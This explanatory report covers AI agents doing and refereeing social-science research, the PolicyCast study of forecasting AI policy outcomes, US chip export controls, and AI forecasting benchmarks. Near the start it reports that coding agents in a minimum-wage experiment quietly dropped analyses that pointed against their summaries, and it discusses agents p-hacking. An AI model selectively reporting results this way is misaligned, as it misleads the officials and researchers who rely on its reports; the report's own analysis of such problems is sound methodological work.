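This removes the evidence against the papers but does not show that they are free of p-hacking. As the research-methods blog Data Colada explains, p-hacking causes bunching only when it is slow, meaning that each new attempt changes the result a little. If an agent switches to a different method, the ratio might jump from 1 to 3, and the test would not detect the p-hacking.

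The agents' logs may be better evidence. Claude Code logs its work, including analyses it abandons. When Cunningham read the logs from his minimum-wage experiment, he found that agents with a summary pointing one way had quietly dropped analyses that pointed the other way. Human researchers rarely keep such complete records, so AI-written research can be easier to check in this respect. An office that commissions it should ask for the logs along with the paper.

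Human papers are an imperfect standard for comparison. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2019) examined more than 12,000 statistical tests from 25 top economics journals and found that selective reporting was a substantial problem in papers using difference-in-differences, the method the Zurich agents used most. It was much less of a problem in randomised trials.

### Language models as referees

Experts can't read every paper, and the number of papers is likely to grow, so journals and policy offices may want language models to do some of the refereeing. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 20% had adopted coding agents, and that those who had were posting more working papers.

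The Unjournal pays experts to review policy-relevant research and publishes their reviews. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and Zhang (2025) had GPT-5 Pro rate 47 papers that these experts had already reviewed, using almost the same instructions. In the few papers they examined closely, the model raised many of the same problems as the experts. But it tended to give higher ratings than the experts did, with more confidence. The expert reviews were already public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

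An office could subtract a few points to correct for generous ratings and widen the model's uncertainty ranges, but it can't correct for a flaw that the model misses. Generous ratings also matter less in a tournament like Zurich's, where the judge only has to pick the better of two papers, unless the judge is more generous to one kind of paper than another.

Authors' names can influence a model too. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) collected 27,090 evaluations of economics papers from a language model while varying details such as the author's reputation and university. The model could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but it was biased. Klotzbücher and colleagues report that the biases found in this line of research favoured elite institutions and prominent men. Removing names from papers is easy and partly fixes the problem.

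An imperfect referee can still save experts time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers make a sound comparison, and a model passes 80% of the sound papers and 30% of the others. It passes 160 sound papers and 240 unsound ones, so experts have 400 papers to read instead of 1,000, and 40% of those are sound instead of 20%. Because most of the papers that pass are still unsound, an official shouldn't trust a paper just because it passed. The model also rejects 40 sound papers, which may be acceptable if the office only wants some good evaluations to work from.

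The Zurich lab could measure these rates for its own judge. It planned to have people evaluate the papers once it had 1,000 of them. If several experts each reviewed the same random sample of 100 papers, without seeing the tournament scores, the lab would learn how often the winning papers make a sound comparison and how often the experts disagree about whether a comparison is sound.

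## PolicyCast: predicting which AI policies pass and whom they help

Officials often want to know what a policy will do before anyone adopts it. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues at Lida Safety, September 2026) tests how well language models can predict this. For the test, the researchers built PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, and 711 published expert analyses of such policies.

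The models had to predict whether a policy passes, which groups it affects, and whether it helps or harms each of them. One case was the 2024 pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. A model predicted that the pilot would help the chipmaker NVIDIA, which matched the answer key. But the model's description of the policy already mentioned NVIDIA's $30 million commitment to the pilot, so the case tested reading comprehension more than forecasting.

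To keep outcomes out of the questions, the researchers gave each policy a decision date and set aside later evidence for the answer key. The models mostly saw a policy's title and a short summary, and software removed phrases such as "signed into law". In some tests they also saw a list of earlier events that led to the policy.

This list reintroduces some hindsight. The researchers took the events from published analyses, and for 229 of the events they kept, the cited analysis came out after the bill's date. The events may well have happened before that date, but an analyst who already knows that a bill passed will tend to mention the events that helped it pass.

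### Predicting passage

The passage test used 99 bills, of which 38 were adopted and 61 failed. A forecaster who knew nothing about the bills could get 62% plain accuracy by always predicting failure. Le and colleagues instead used *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the shares of adopted and failed bills predicted correctly. Always predicting failure scores 0.50 on this measure, because it gets all of the failed bills right and none of the adopted ones.

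| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill is US federal | 0.86 |
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
| The text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| A discussion among eight AI agents | 0.96 |

Congress enacts very few AI bills, so a rule that predicts that federal bills will fail and all others will pass does better than a language model reading the text. The rule doesn't help the Senate staffer with the sample memo, because it gives every federal bill the same answer. A model can also score well on a list that mixes federal and other bills just by identifying where each bill comes from, so the staffer would learn more from a score on federal bills alone.

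Adding earlier events raised the score to 0.89, three points above the simple rule. That lead amounts to two or three adopted bills, or about four failed ones, and could easily be chance. The list of events was empty for 64% of the bills, and the whole improvement over the text alone came from the other 36%.

The 0.96 can't be treated as a pure test of forecasting, because 64% of the bills predate the end of the models' training and the training data may have included their outcomes. The researchers also have incomplete records of which models and bills were used to calculate the figure.

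### Models that remember the outcome

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contains both news of an event and later articles about its outcome, so a model can appear to predict an outcome when it is repeating what it has read. *Large Language Models* (2024), a methods paper for economists, tested this with 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted House passage or failure correctly for 91.2% of bills and Senate passage or failure correctly for 92.5%.

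The paper attributes this accuracy to leaked training data, but the accuracy figures don't show that. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have been slightly more accurate. A second test provides better evidence of memorization. When given the first half of each bill's description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. It still completed 330 when told to ignore everything after the bill's introduction.

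Le and colleagues found signs of the same problem. They asked models six questions about events from 2023 onward. GPT-3.5's training data supposedly ends in September 2021, yet four of its answers contained a term associated with the correct answer. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because the test only looks for particular words. The result still matters because GPT-3.5 was the only one of their three main models whose training data was supposed to end before the 2024 policies used to test help-or-harm predictions.

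Researchers can avoid leakage by training models only on text from before a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, but they are tiny by current standards and would probably analyze policy poorly. PolicyCast's main models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models should predict better, but their training data may also include more of the outcomes, so testing them on the same 99 bills wouldn't show how much better they predict.

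The cleanest test is to record forecasts for pending bills. Federal bills expire if they have not become law by the end of a Congress, so forecasts about the next Congress's bills would all resolve by January 2029.

### How rarely AI bills become law

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a whole class of similar cases. Le and colleagues searched the records of every Congress since 2015 and found 558 bills with AI-related titles, of which 14 had become law, or 2.5%. In their passage test, 38% of the bills were adopted. This difference has a large effect on what a prediction of "pass" is worth. Suppose a model correctly classifies 89% of adopted bills and 89% of failed ones:

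| | 99 test bills | 558 federal AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted bills it expects to pass | 34 of 38 | 12 of 14 |
| Failed bills it expects to pass | 7 of 61 | 60 of 544 |
| Share of its "pass" predictions that are right | 83% | 17% |

When this model predicts that a federal AI bill will pass, the bill has only a 17% chance of passing. The prediction is still useful because that is about seven times the base rate, but the model's score of 0.89 would badly mislead the staffer.

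The right base rate depends on the legislature. US states enacted 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. For bills on all subjects, *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) puts the average enactment rate across states at over 30%.

It also depends on what counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, compared with PolicyCast's 14. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected topics, listed one as of May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images shared without consent.

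Counting bills by title misses proposals that become law inside other bills. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson call these "hitchhikers" in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) and find that more Senate bills become law as parts of House laws than on their own. The memo's incident-reporting clause could pass this way, for example as a section of the annual defence authorisation act. A forecast that the bill "will pass" should specify whether passage inside another bill counts.

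### Earlier predictions of laws and votes

People used software to predict legislation long before current language models. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) forecast whether 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015 would become law. For each Congress, Nay trained his models only on earlier ones, so the training data could not include the outcomes being predicted.

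He scored the forecasts partly with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the bill became law, 0 if not), averaged over all bills. Lower is better. About 3.65% of the bills became law, so a forecaster who gave every bill that probability would score

0.0365 × (1 − 0.0365)² + 0.9635 × (0 − 0.0365)² ≈ 0.035.

Using each bill's text and facts such as its sponsor's party, all as of introduction, Nay's best model scored 0.029. With the latest version of each bill, the score improved to 0.021. Much of that gain probably comes from using information closer to the outcome. The text of 87% of bills never changed after introduction, mostly because the bills did not advance, so a revised bill has usually already got further than most. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act was first a short measure on housing taxes for service members, and the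 model's predicted chance of it passing rose from 23% to 60% between the two versions.

Nay also found that when a bill was introduced, facts about its sponsor and committee predicted enactment better than its text did. PolicyCast's results on jurisdiction and text, ten years later, are consistent with this. The few bills that become law are hard to identify elsewhere too. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports a score of 0.86 out of 1 for bills that failed but only 0.41 for those that became law.

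Predicting how individual legislators vote is easier. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the US House with AI agents, each given a profile of the member's career, district and past votes. The agents for party and committee leaders voted first, and the others saw the results before voting. The agents predicted about 92% of votes correctly. When the researchers swapped the names of members with opposing views, accuracy fell by less than two points, so the agents mostly relied on the profiles rather than on what the model remembered about the members. However, the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, so some may contain information from after the votes.

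*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) did something similar for 47 votes in 2024. Its best model scored 0.793, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the most common vote gets 0.666. The model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on parties at either end of the political spectrum. It was also given the speeches that each political group made before the vote, without the speakers' names.

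Both studies cover only proposals that reached a vote. Most bills in Congress never do, so a staffer with a newly drafted bill mainly needs to know whether it will get a vote.

### Predicting who gains and who loses

To test predictions of help and harm, Le and colleagues sorted affected parties into 12 categories, such as model developers and suppliers of computing power. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision P (the share of a model's "help" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of real "help" cases it finds):

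F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated this separately for "help" and "harm" and took the average, called macro-F1. Always giving the more common answer would be right in 62% of the 1,331 test cases. The F1 would be 2 × 0.62 × 1 / 1.62 ≈ 0.77 for that answer and zero for the other, so the macro-F1 would be only 0.38.

| Model | Who is affected (F1) | Help or harm (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.51 |
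| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on earlier policies | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

After fine-tuning, a small model easily beat two much larger ones. It may have learned something about policy, but also how this dataset assigns its labels. When the researchers tested it on named organisations, using only labels that a person had researched, fine-tuning raised the score much less, from 0.61 to 0.69. But the gain may be smaller just because individual organisations are harder to predict than broad categories.

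All the models were worse at identifying who is affected. Qwen2.5-72B found 90% of the affected categories, but its F1 of 0.40 implies that only about a quarter of the categories it named were in the answer key. Some of the others may have been affected even though no analyst mentioned them.

### Checking the answer key

The scores are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. For part of the data, one person read the policy and other evidence, then decided whether the policy helped or harmed an organisation. To test how reliable such judgements are, two people labelled the same 90 pairs of organisations and policies as help, harm, neutral or uncertain. They agreed on 65 pairs (72.2%).

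They would have agreed on some pairs even if they had labelled at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Le and colleagues report a kappa of 0.598, or about 0.60. Solving for Pₑ gives

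Pₑ = (Pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.722 − 0.598) / (1 − 0.598) ≈ 0.31.

If the two annotators had assigned the four labels at random, each using them as often as they actually did, they would therefore have agreed about 31% of the time. They agreed 41 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 69. On a common scale, this is "moderate" agreement, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that its cut-offs are arbitrary.

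Most of the annotators' disagreements were about whether a policy had a clear effect. They agreed on 39 of the 41 pairs where both chose help or harm, but on only 26 of the other 49, where at least one chose neutral or uncertain. The help-or-harm scores leave out neutral cases, so they measure the models on the kind of question that people find easier. Someone using a model on a new policy doesn't know in advance which groups the policy will clearly affect.

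Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than a person, produced many of the labels. For a more detailed test with 34 roles, such as chipmakers and AI labs, it extracted from the published analyses which roles each policy affected and how. The agreement between the two annotators does not cover these labels.

Even perfect labels of this kind would record what analysts wrote, not what happened to the people and companies affected. In a hypothetical example, a government requires AI developers to buy an expensive licence. Analysts agree that this will harm the largest developers, and a model that predicts the same scores a point. Five years later, the licence has driven smaller rivals out of the market and the largest developers are more profitable than before. The model's score would stay the same because nobody updates the answer key. A high score means that a model agrees with experts, so it can be used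 to estimate what they would probably say without consulting them. Checking whether the experts are right requires measuring the policy's effects, often years later.

### Simulated negotiations

Some researchers hope to do better by having AI agents play the governments and companies involved and negotiate with one another. The results can read like records of real negotiations. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 such simulations, 15 of which were validated only by whether their results seemed plausible. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) also found that the field had not adequately addressed validation.

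In PolicyCast, role-playing made predictions worse. Models' help-or-harm scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.77 when a single prompt covered all the affected roles, and from 0.60 to 0.65 when a separate agent played each role. The scores changed by at most 0.02 when the agents could read each other's answers and revise their own.

Longer conversations didn't help either. The researchers ran 20 rounds of discussion on 20 policies, where the starting score was 0.73. Private messages between agents lowered it by 0.09, and showing every agent all the current answers lowered it by 0.04. A debate format left it unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4% of their answers.

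The agents did sometimes change their plans after receiving a proposal, so the researchers tested whether the arguments had persuaded them. They took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another's proposal, restarted the agent from the same point and varied what it saw:

| What the agent saw | Adopted the proposed action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The proposal with its full argument | 35.5% |
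| The action, named as an option | 40.5% |

Naming the option worked at least as well as arguing for it. The five-point difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the arguments added anything. In the original transcript, a good argument for the proposal is followed by acceptance, so a reader would naturally conclude that the argument had worked. A lobbyist who planned a campaign around it would be relying on something that had no measurable effect even in the simulation.

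Instructions can also determine which alliances form. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese parties. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did, and 23 of those included both governments. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is too large to ignore. Someone who saw only the second set might report that a US-China deal was within reach.

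Agents can also pick the right partners but misdescribe their relationship. In the simulation of the National AI Research Resource pilot, the NVIDIA and Microsoft agents each proposed a partnership with the other to supply computing power. Both companies contributed, but through separate commitments to a government programme. Comparing the agents' proposals with the public record is enough to find this mistake.

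No such record exists for a policy that nobody has adopted, but a reader can still ask for the prompts and rerun the simulation with one instruction changed. *PoliticalSim* (2026), a newer simulation of elections and legislatures, makes this easier by letting researchers switch off one mechanism at a time, such as party discipline. It also reproduces some real election results and some patterns known from political science, such as wealthier voters tending to support conservative parties. These matches are better evidence than a plausible transcript, though a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of those patterns.

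The reader can discard a coalition that disappears when the prompt no longer suggests it. A coalition that still forms is worth discussing with people who know the governments involved. They may think of reasons for a government to refuse to join that no agent raised.

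## US chip export controls: forecasts that resolve late

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. PolicyCast's agents simulated the negotiations around these controls. What happened afterwards can be studied without a simulation, but more than four years later officials and researchers still disagree about how the controls affected Chinese AI.

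### The aims of the 2022 controls

The rule added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods. It also required licences for items going to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, according to a summary in Converge Digest. JD Supra reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to restrict technology that China uses to produce advanced military systems.

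Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, thought the controls went further. In *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, he wrote that one aim was to "strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries". He argued that China shares its commercial AI so closely with its army that the United States could not target the army alone. A few weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

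These aims rested on a prediction. Officials had noticed that AI models improve with larger training runs, so they expected labs without the best chips to fall behind. But the aims set no date and no measure of success, and a forecaster in 2022 could have turned them into two very different questions:

- **Outcome:** "In October 2026, will the best Chinese model trail the best American one by at least a year?"
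- **Effect:** "In October 2026, will the gap be larger than it would have been without the controls?"

The first resolves in four years if everyone agrees on how to measure the gap. The second may never resolve.

### Four years of amendments

The policy itself changed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists several flaws in the 2022 rule. Its drafters underestimated how far Chinese labs could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The rule also relied on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre Chinese-made processor, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres.

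BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended them to 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to its restricted list, as Axios (2024) reported. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but four months later the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

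By 2026, China was also restricting the chip trade. The United States was willing to sell it Nvidia's H200 chips, but in January Beijing told customs agents to block them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. President Trump said China had not bought any "because they chose not to", as quoted by Brookings.

The latest change, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres outside China, as they had long done. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek used Nvidia's A100 chips this way through third parties. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold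 is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

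Anyone making a forecast about "the export controls" in 2022 therefore had to anticipate all of this, including Beijing's refusal to buy, unless they meant only the original rule, which lasted about a year.

### Measuring the gap

Even how far Chinese models trail American ones is hard to settle. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind.

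The choice of test explains much of the difference. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. A lab can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and public tests become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because it is part of the department that runs the controls, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

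Percentages make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's estimate that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July the Chinese model scored 32.2% on a set of cyberattack tests, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Someone worried about military uses would probably care more about the cyberattack results.

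Measuring the gap in months is also ambiguous, because labs release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 105 today, and American models scored 100 nine months ago and 110 three months ago. The Chinese model is nine months behind if compared with the older American model and three months behind if compared with the newer one. A straight line between the two American scores puts it six months behind. The blogger scaling01 prefers the straight-line estimate in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

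Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is close to CAISI's figure, so the 2022 forecaster who predicted a gap of at least a year was probably wrong. But the size of the gap doesn't measure the controls' effect, which depends on what the gap would have been without them. The controls added about six months if the gap would otherwise have been two months, but none if it would have been eight anyway.

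### Why Chinese models kept up

Some researchers conclude from the small gap that the controls have not held back Chinese models much. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) agrees about model quality but argues that the controls badly hurt Chinese chipmaking. It argues that without American pressure on the Netherlands, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 and would probably have bought many more. SMIC could then have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. With the controls in place, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

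This counterfactual is more convincing than most because it starts from a specific sale that the Dutch government blocked. The later steps are guesses, since nobody knows how well SMIC would have used the machines.

For the models, there are at least three other explanations, and each gives a different idea of what the controls did.

One explanation is that Chinese labs had plenty of chips despite the controls. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. In 2024 China legally imported around a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to AI Frontiers. On this account, the controls had not really been tested, and the gap between US and Chinese AI should widen as the old chips age and enforcement improves.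 An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief argues that the controls work even with smuggling, because they make Chinese AI development much more expensive.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

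Both sides have a motive for their account. The official can explain why the controls did not produce a bigger gap without conceding that they failed, and the developers get more credit. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much worse the models would be without it. Distillation also can't replace chips entirely, because training the new model still requires them.

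The last explanation is that Chinese labs became more efficient. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and said that it matched models three or four times that size. A Brookings commentary cites an earlier Z.AI model that relied entirely on Chinese chips. But if a chip shortage pushed labs to become efficient, their efficiency is partly an effect of the controls, which could even have narrowed the gap in the long run.

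The controls may also matter more for running models than for training them. DeepSeek had to limit access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Comparing the best US and Chinese models would not show this effect.

By April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumed that chip controls alone would not stop China's progress, and the Internet Governance Project (2026) thought the debate had already moved from whether the controls could contain China to how long they could delay it.

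The next few months could have offered a cleaner test of the chip rule's effects if OpenAI and Anthropic had not also been making distillation harder. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI's next flagship model is already late, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, both the chip rule and the safeguards will be plausible causes.

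### The number that nobody scores

Moonshot's estimate is a *conditional forecast*, a probability or prediction that applies only if something else happens. To judge a policy, an official needs two conditional forecasts, one that assumes the policy is in place and one that assumes it isn't.

Suppose an AI gives an outcome a 60% chance if the government adopts a policy and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Together, these forecasts amount to a claim that the policy raises the chance by 30 percentage points. If the government adopts the policy and the outcome occurs, the first forecast gets a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, but the second can't be scored because its condition wasn't met.

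Three AIs could make very different claims about the policy and get the same score:

| | With the policy | Without it | Claimed effect | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 60% | 30% | +30 points | 0.16 |
| AI 2 | 60% | 58% | +2 points | 0.16 |
| AI 3 | 60% | 90% | −30 points | 0.16 |

The first would recommend the policy to a government that wants the outcome, and the third would strongly advise against it. The result gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

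Conditional forecasts can also mislead when both numbers are exactly right, because governments don't adopt policies at random. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that Chinese labs are about to advance quickly. Washington tightens its controls in 80% of the cases where they are, and in 20% of the cases where they are not. Tighter controls always cut the chance that the gap closes by ten points:

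| | Gap closes without tighter controls | Gap closes with them |
|---|---|---|
| Labs advancing quickly | 60% | 50% |
| Labs advancing slowly | 20% | 10% |

If Washington tightens the controls, there is an 80% chance that the labs are advancing quickly, so a perfect forecaster would put the chance of the gap closing at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If it doesn't, the forecast would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. An official who mistook the difference for the effect of the controls would think they *raise* the chance of China catching up by 14 points, when they lower it by ten points whether or not the labs are advancing quickly.

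The official can avoid this by asking, for example, what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to tighten the controls. An AI can answer that, but nobody can score the answer directly because the toss won't happen.

### Partial remedies

Policy offices can forecast measures that change sooner. For the remote-access rule, they could forecast how many data centres will apply for licences by February, or the price of renting a chip. The hourly rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to a price index cited by The Business Times. That might mean that Chinese customers are leaving, but new supply would also lower the price. Short-run measures also have a poor record on chip controls. Throughout 2023 and 2024, the controls kept the best chips out of legal trade with China, which looked like success, but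 Chinese models kept improving.

Researchers can estimate a policy's effects by comparing places that adopt it at different times. The November rule covers five new countries by name, so someone could compare data centres in Malaysia with those in a country not on the list. But if Chinese customers move from Malaysia to that other country, usage falls in one and rises in the other, and the comparison exaggerates the rule's effect on China's total computing power. There is also only one China, so comparing countries can't show how good its models would have been without the rule. State laws on incident reporting suit this method better, though companies that operate nationally may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere.

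Officials can get faster results by piloting a policy on a small group. For example, BIS could inspect a random 100 of 400 data centres and see whether fewer chips go missing there than at the other 300. It can't test the export controls in the same way by lifting them temporarily, because companies that expect the restrictions to return would stock up on chips, and a Chinese lab that trained a model during the trial would keep it afterwards.

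The remaining option is to score many forecasts together, because one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%. A forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score. On a single question, the better forecaster wins by 0.07 if the event happens and loses by 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes about 340 independent questions before the expected difference is twice its standard error. By Stanford HAI's count, Congress passed 25 laws on AI in ten years, so enacted laws alone would not supply enough questions.

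Pooling also doesn't remove the selection problem. If an AI forecasts 200 proposals and governments adopt half of them, an office can score the "with" forecasts on the adopted half and the "without" forecasts on the rejected half. But the adopted proposals will differ from the rejected ones, as in the example of the tighter controls. Choosing which proposals to adopt by lottery would fix this. With 50 adopted and 50 rejected, outcome rates of 60% and 30% would give an estimated effect of 30 percentage points, plus or minus about 19. Governments occasionally allocate programme places by lottery, but they don't use lotteries to decide which countries may buy chips.

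### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have become good at forecasting questions that resolve within months. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that also writes the questions and works out the answers. Its AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company reports. Other agents then checked whether each question was interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, more than a third of them about regulation or US government policy. All had to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

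In January 2026 three agents looked up each answer, with a fourth to break ties. An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors, two of them on questions the system should have thrown out. This took 13 minutes a question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions were defective, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

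*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reused 1,417 of these questions for a test called Bench to the Future 2. Agents could use only a stored collection of about 15 million web pages, so they could not look up what happened. The fixed collection makes the test repeatable, but only for models whose training ended before October 2025. The training data of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to include some of the answers.

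| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The overall "yes" rate given for every question | about 0.20 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |
| The researchers' combined system | 0.119 |

Technical failures removed some questions for Grok and the combined system, but this hardly changes the comparison, because Opus scored 0.130 on the questions left for the combined system. The combined system uses methods such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases. It cost $1.68 a question, compared with $0.55 for Opus, and its output was much more likely to discuss at length how the forecast might be wrong.

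Neither study compares the agents with people on the same questions, but ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people this way. In the first half of 2026, its best language model scored 0.102, behind the 0.085 of the median forecast of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute called the gap modest and projected that it would close in January 2027. ForecastBench's questions differ from those in Bench to the Future 2, so the 0.102 doesn't mean that the model was better than the combined system. The ForecastBench models also had little help from search or other tools, and the newest models are probably closer to the superforecasters or already level with them.

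The remaining mistakes matter for policy. Experts looked at 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many involved misjudging what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they said. A Nigerian university union had begun a two-week warning strike in October 2025 and threatened that the next phase would be "total". Opus gave a 72% chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least a week. The combined system gave 30%, on the grounds that talks were making progress and the union usually allowed the government more time. No such strike happened, so Opus scored 0.52 and the combined system 0.09 (lower is better).

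Forecasting the effect of the H200 sales required the same kind of judgment. Even a forecaster who understood the chips well would have got the effect wrong by assuming that Beijing would let companies buy them because the companies needed them.

### From months to years

Some of this skill may well carry over to longer forecasts, because looking for comparable cases, weighing conflicting evidence and avoiding overconfidence also help with a five-year question. The newer models also did better on many unrelated subjects at once, so they have probably learned more than a few tricks.

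But predicting "no change" works better on short questions than over longer periods. About 71% of the 1,499 questions resolved "no", often because little changes in ten weeks. Suppose a regulation has a 15% chance of changing significantly in any quarter. "No change" is then right 85% of the time over one quarter, but only about 7% of the time (0.85¹⁶) over four years. Liptay and colleagues found that Opus sometimes relied too heavily on past rates after the conditions behind them had changed, even within a few months. Philip Tetlock, who ran some of the largest forecasting tournaments, found that human experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance when they forecast around five years ahead.

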